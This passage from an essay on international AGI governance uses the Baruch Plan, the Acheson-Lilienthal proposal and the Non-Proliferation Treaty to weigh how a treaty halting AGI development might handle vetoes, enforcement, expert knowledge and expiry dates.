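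The written rule might not hold in practice, either. If any of the five could build AGI alone and the others couldn't stop it, the first row would apply whatever the treaty required. The same would be true of any government that kept its chips and engineers and had a military too strong to challenge. Requiring unanimity has the opposite danger, because a state that benefits from the halt could keep it going forever. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone survives.

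The veto that Baruch wanted to abolish protected violators from punishment, whereas a veto on ending the halt would protect the halt. A treaty has no reason to treat the two alike. Governments could punish violations by majority vote, or automatically, while requiring a larger majority to end the halt.

Someone would also have to know enough about AGI to make decisions about it. Baruch gave this need for knowledge as his reason for having the Authority lead the world in atomic research. If a halt stopped all advanced work, governments would have to rely on old models, theory and whatever alignment researchers had learned from small experiments. If one laboratory could continue, it would have better evidence, but its staff would also have the strongest interest in the decision and the best chance of building AGI first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that some researchers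 have revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control, under which rivals would at least work in the same place.

A halt could also have an expiry date, so that it would continue only if governments renewed it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after twenty-five years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a formal vote. The five recognised nuclear powers still had their weapons. Countries asked to join an AI halt would remember that, and would want to know in advance whether everyone could restart development on the same day or whether the enforcers would restart first.
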